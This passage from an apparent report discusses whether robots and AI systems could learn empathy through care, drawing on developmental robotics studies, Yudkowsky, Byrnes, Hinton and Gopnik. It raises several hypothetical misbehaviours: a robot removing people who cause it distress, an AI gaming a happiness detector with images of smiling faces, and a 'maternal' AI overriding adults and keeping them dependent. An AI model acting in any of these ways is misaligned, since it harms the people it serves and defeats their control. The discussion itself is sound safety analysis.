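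Balkenius and colleagues recognize that watching alone does not determine what a robot learns. A robot that sees someone hit could come to think less of the attacker or of the victim, and they say that both happen. They cite an experiment in which children who had watched an adult attack a doll were more likely to attack it themselves. They also ask how good we are as models, since what the robot learns will depend on where it spends its "formative years". A robot raised in a cruel household might learn cruelty, much as the abused toddlers responded to crying with attacks.

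They acknowledge other limits too. Their robot has no language, and it would struggle with a norm such as not flying a flag upside down, because breaking it need not visibly hurt anyone. The proposal is a framework, but it includes an idea for an experiment in which robots with different developmental histories would face the same scene of one person hitting another. This would be a machine version of the pretend knee injury, and it would measure something much closer to concern than the play mat did.

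### Does real empathy have to grow the way ours did?

In *Your Robot Will Feel You Now*, roboticists Lim and Yalçin (2026) argue that a machine's history matters for another reason. They suggest that authentic empathy may require a process of creation that mirrors the human one. They compare a robot's empathy to a theme park castle, which may have the right towers and parapets but would be more convincing if craftspeople had built it with 18th-century methods.

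They set out the requirements in stages. A robot could have something like distress when its battery runs low or its motors overheat, and a central hub, modelled on the insula, could mark such states as good or bad. Programming a reaction to each bad state would not be enough, so the robot would also need to learn what feelings mean through experience with people. Lim and Hiroshi Okuno built a basic version in 2015, with bodily states, an artificial insula and human caregivers who expressed praise, prohibition, comfort and requests for attention.

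The castle comparison concerns whether we should call a robot's empathy real, not whether the robot would help anyone. A castle built last year could keep out attackers as well as an old one. Lim and Yalçin also mention that robots, unlike people, can build on one another's learning. Suppose engineers raise one robot with loving caregivers and copy its memory into a thousand others. The copies would behave like the first, although nobody had raised them. Their empathy would be real if an upbringing matters because of the changes it leaves in the brain, but an imitation, like a theme-park castle, if the upbringing itself matters.

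Lim and Yalçin are unsure whether anyone should build such robots. A robot that can really feel bad can suffer, and making it suffer so that it understands us seems hard to justify. It would also be driven to reduce its own pain, and might try to remove the sources of that pain, including people who come to it for empathy, such as someone who talks about their grief every evening. This is the disconnection problem from the coupling experiments, except that the robot would remove the person instead of the link.

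### Would love do anything to a machine?

All these projects assume that a machine treated like a child can change as a child does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008) that this assumption is mistaken. The name comes from a science fiction story in which a captain finds a lever on an alien ship that lets the ship pass through asteroids. He takes the lever back to his own ship and expects it to work there.

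On Yudkowsky's view, parental love is the lever, and the machinery is a brain that evolution built to respond to love. We notice the lever because parents differ in how they treat their children, but nearly all children have the machinery, so we forget about it. His argument runs as follows:

1. A response that depends on conditions needs more machinery than one that does not. An animal that grows thick fur only in the cold needs the genes for fur and also a way to sense cold and connect it to fur growth.
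2. Becoming kind when treated kindly is a conditional response of this sort.
3. Humans have it because of millions of years of natural selection in particular conditions.
4. A machine does not have it unless someone builds it in.
5. So raising a machine lovingly will not by itself make it kind.

He argues that nobody could raise a fish as a Mormon, however good the teaching. Human children do not just absorb what surrounds them either. Those who grow up hearing a mixture of broken languages develop one with full grammar, because their brains are predisposed to it. He also argues that a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would still have that goal after a happy childhood.

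The evidence in this report supports much of this argument. Nearly all the studies compare children, who all have human brains, or animals of a single species, so they cannot show what a creature needs to respond to care at all. We cannot infer from a link between comforting and concern in toddlers that comforting a robot would affect it.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now studies AI safety, makes a related argument from neuroscience. He thinks that much of the human brain learns from experience, but that older parts, such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, supply innate drives that determine what the rest learns to want. These include social drives, which make us care how others feel and what they think of us. Upbringing acts on these drives, so a machine without them could grow up in a loving family and learn a lot about people while remaining indifferent to them. Byrnes compares such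 a machine to a psychopath.

He also reads twin and adoption studies as showing that, within the ordinary range of homes, parents have little lasting effect on their children's adult personalities. If so, anyone who tried to make a machine kind by raising it like a child would be copying the less important part of how children become kind. The twin studies of empathy fit his claim about ordinary homes. But in the adoption study by Hyde and colleagues, praise weakened an inherited risk, which is slight evidence that the drives don't explain everything.

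### What if designers supply the drives as well?

Yudkowsky aimed the objection at plans to raise a machine whose inner workings nobody has specified, and it is strongest against them. Asada, Cañamero and their colleagues do specify how their robots work. The robots calm down when stroked or learn from a mirrored smile because the designers built those responses in. Asada's later *Artificial Pain May Induce Empathy, Morality, and Ethics* (2019) also starts from built-in mechanisms. The robot would first experience pain itself and then learn to share the pain of others, with its body and social interaction both shaping its development. Byrnes is trying to work out how human social drives operate, so that designers might one day build something similar.

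A drive for comfort gives a robot a reason to seek people out, but does not make it care what happens to them. Atzil and colleagues' account of infants leaves the same gap. A robot that developed more as humans do would start with some response to others' distress, which the care it received could strengthen, direct or weaken.

Yudkowsky argues that unconditional niceness is easier to program than niceness that appears only after a good childhood, so designers who cannot program the first certainly cannot program the second. This is persuasive if programmers can write niceness down, but less so if they can only recognise it in examples. In that case the machine must learn from people anyway, and the way they treat it may be one of the things it learns from.

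His argument also assumes that programmers write such responses "line by line", which was truer of AI in 2008 than it is now. Lim and Yalçin note that large language models learn to produce empathic replies from huge amounts of human text, without an underlying theory of empathy. A model could therefore learn from novels and conversations that people respond to kindness with kindness, and do the same. That is an exception to the claim that someone must deliberately build in each response.

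But a machine can imitate the response without being changed by care. In most current systems, a conversation leaves the underlying network unchanged, so a user who is patient with a chatbot for a year has not raised it. Developers could train a model on its own conversations, but the effect would depend on what the training rewarded. Yudkowsky's deeper point still holds, because how a machine responds to its treatment depends on its makers' choices.

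The experiments so far are modest by comparison with these ideas:

| Work | Needs or drives | What people supply | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watanabe and colleagues' robot | Simple emotional states | Mirrored expressions | Whether it learned to match a caregiver's expressions |
| Hiolle and colleagues' AIBO | Arousal at unfamiliar things | Strokes and a visible face | How well it learned about toys, and whether people wanted to help it |
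| Balkenius and colleagues' moral robot | Internal bodily variables | Reactions and examples | Nothing yet |
| Yoshida and Man's agents | Energy, coupled to a partner's | Nothing | Whether they fed the partner |

Some of these robots were looked after by people and some of the agents learned to help, but none did both. The interactions were also very short. The AIBO received care for ten minutes at a time, whereas a three-month-old baby has already had hundreds of feeds. Proposals for raising AI systems through months or years of interaction therefore rest almost entirely on the comparison with children.

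### Should the machine be the mother?

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, suggested reversing the roles, with the machine as the mother. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said developers should give AI systems maternal instincts. He reasoned that machines will probably become more intelligent than we are, and that the only example he knows of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one is a mother controlled by her baby. He admitted he did not know how to do this technically.

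Hinton's proposal does not require the machine to have been cared for, because the instinct would be built in first. That makes it close to Preston's view that human concern grew out of the care mammals give their young. It also avoids much of Yudkowsky's objection, since the instinct would not depend on upbringing.

However, Yudkowsky had already criticised a similar proposal. *Super-intelligent machines*, a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, suggested first training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent ones, which would be rewarded when we are happy. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky objects that such a machine might do best by filling the world with tiny images of smiling faces, which its detector would count as happy people. A mother can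 tell her baby from a photograph of a baby, and a designer would have to make sure that the machine cares about that difference too.

Harlow's monkeys are another reason not to rely on the word "instinct". The females he raised in isolation had whatever maternal instincts rhesus monkeys inherit, yet they mistreated their first infants. If maternal care in primates depends on early experience, copying it in a machine may mean copying some of that experience, or finding out what the experience does to the brain and building that in directly.

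Mothers also do not obey their babies. A mother takes scissors away from a toddler who badly wants them, and an AI with maternal instincts might treat adults the same way. Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguishes care from both obedience and control. In her view, a good caregiver takes on another person's interests and helps that person become able to pursue their own goals, even ones the caregiver would not have chosen. A machine that kept people safe, fed and dependent would fail by this standard, even if it behaved warmly.

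Gopnik has also argued that parents come to love their children by looking after them, as well as looking after them out of love. If she is right, the experiences that lead to concern for others include caring for someone as well as being cared for. Harlow's monkeys offer a hint of this too, since the mothers raised in isolation treated their later infants better than their first.
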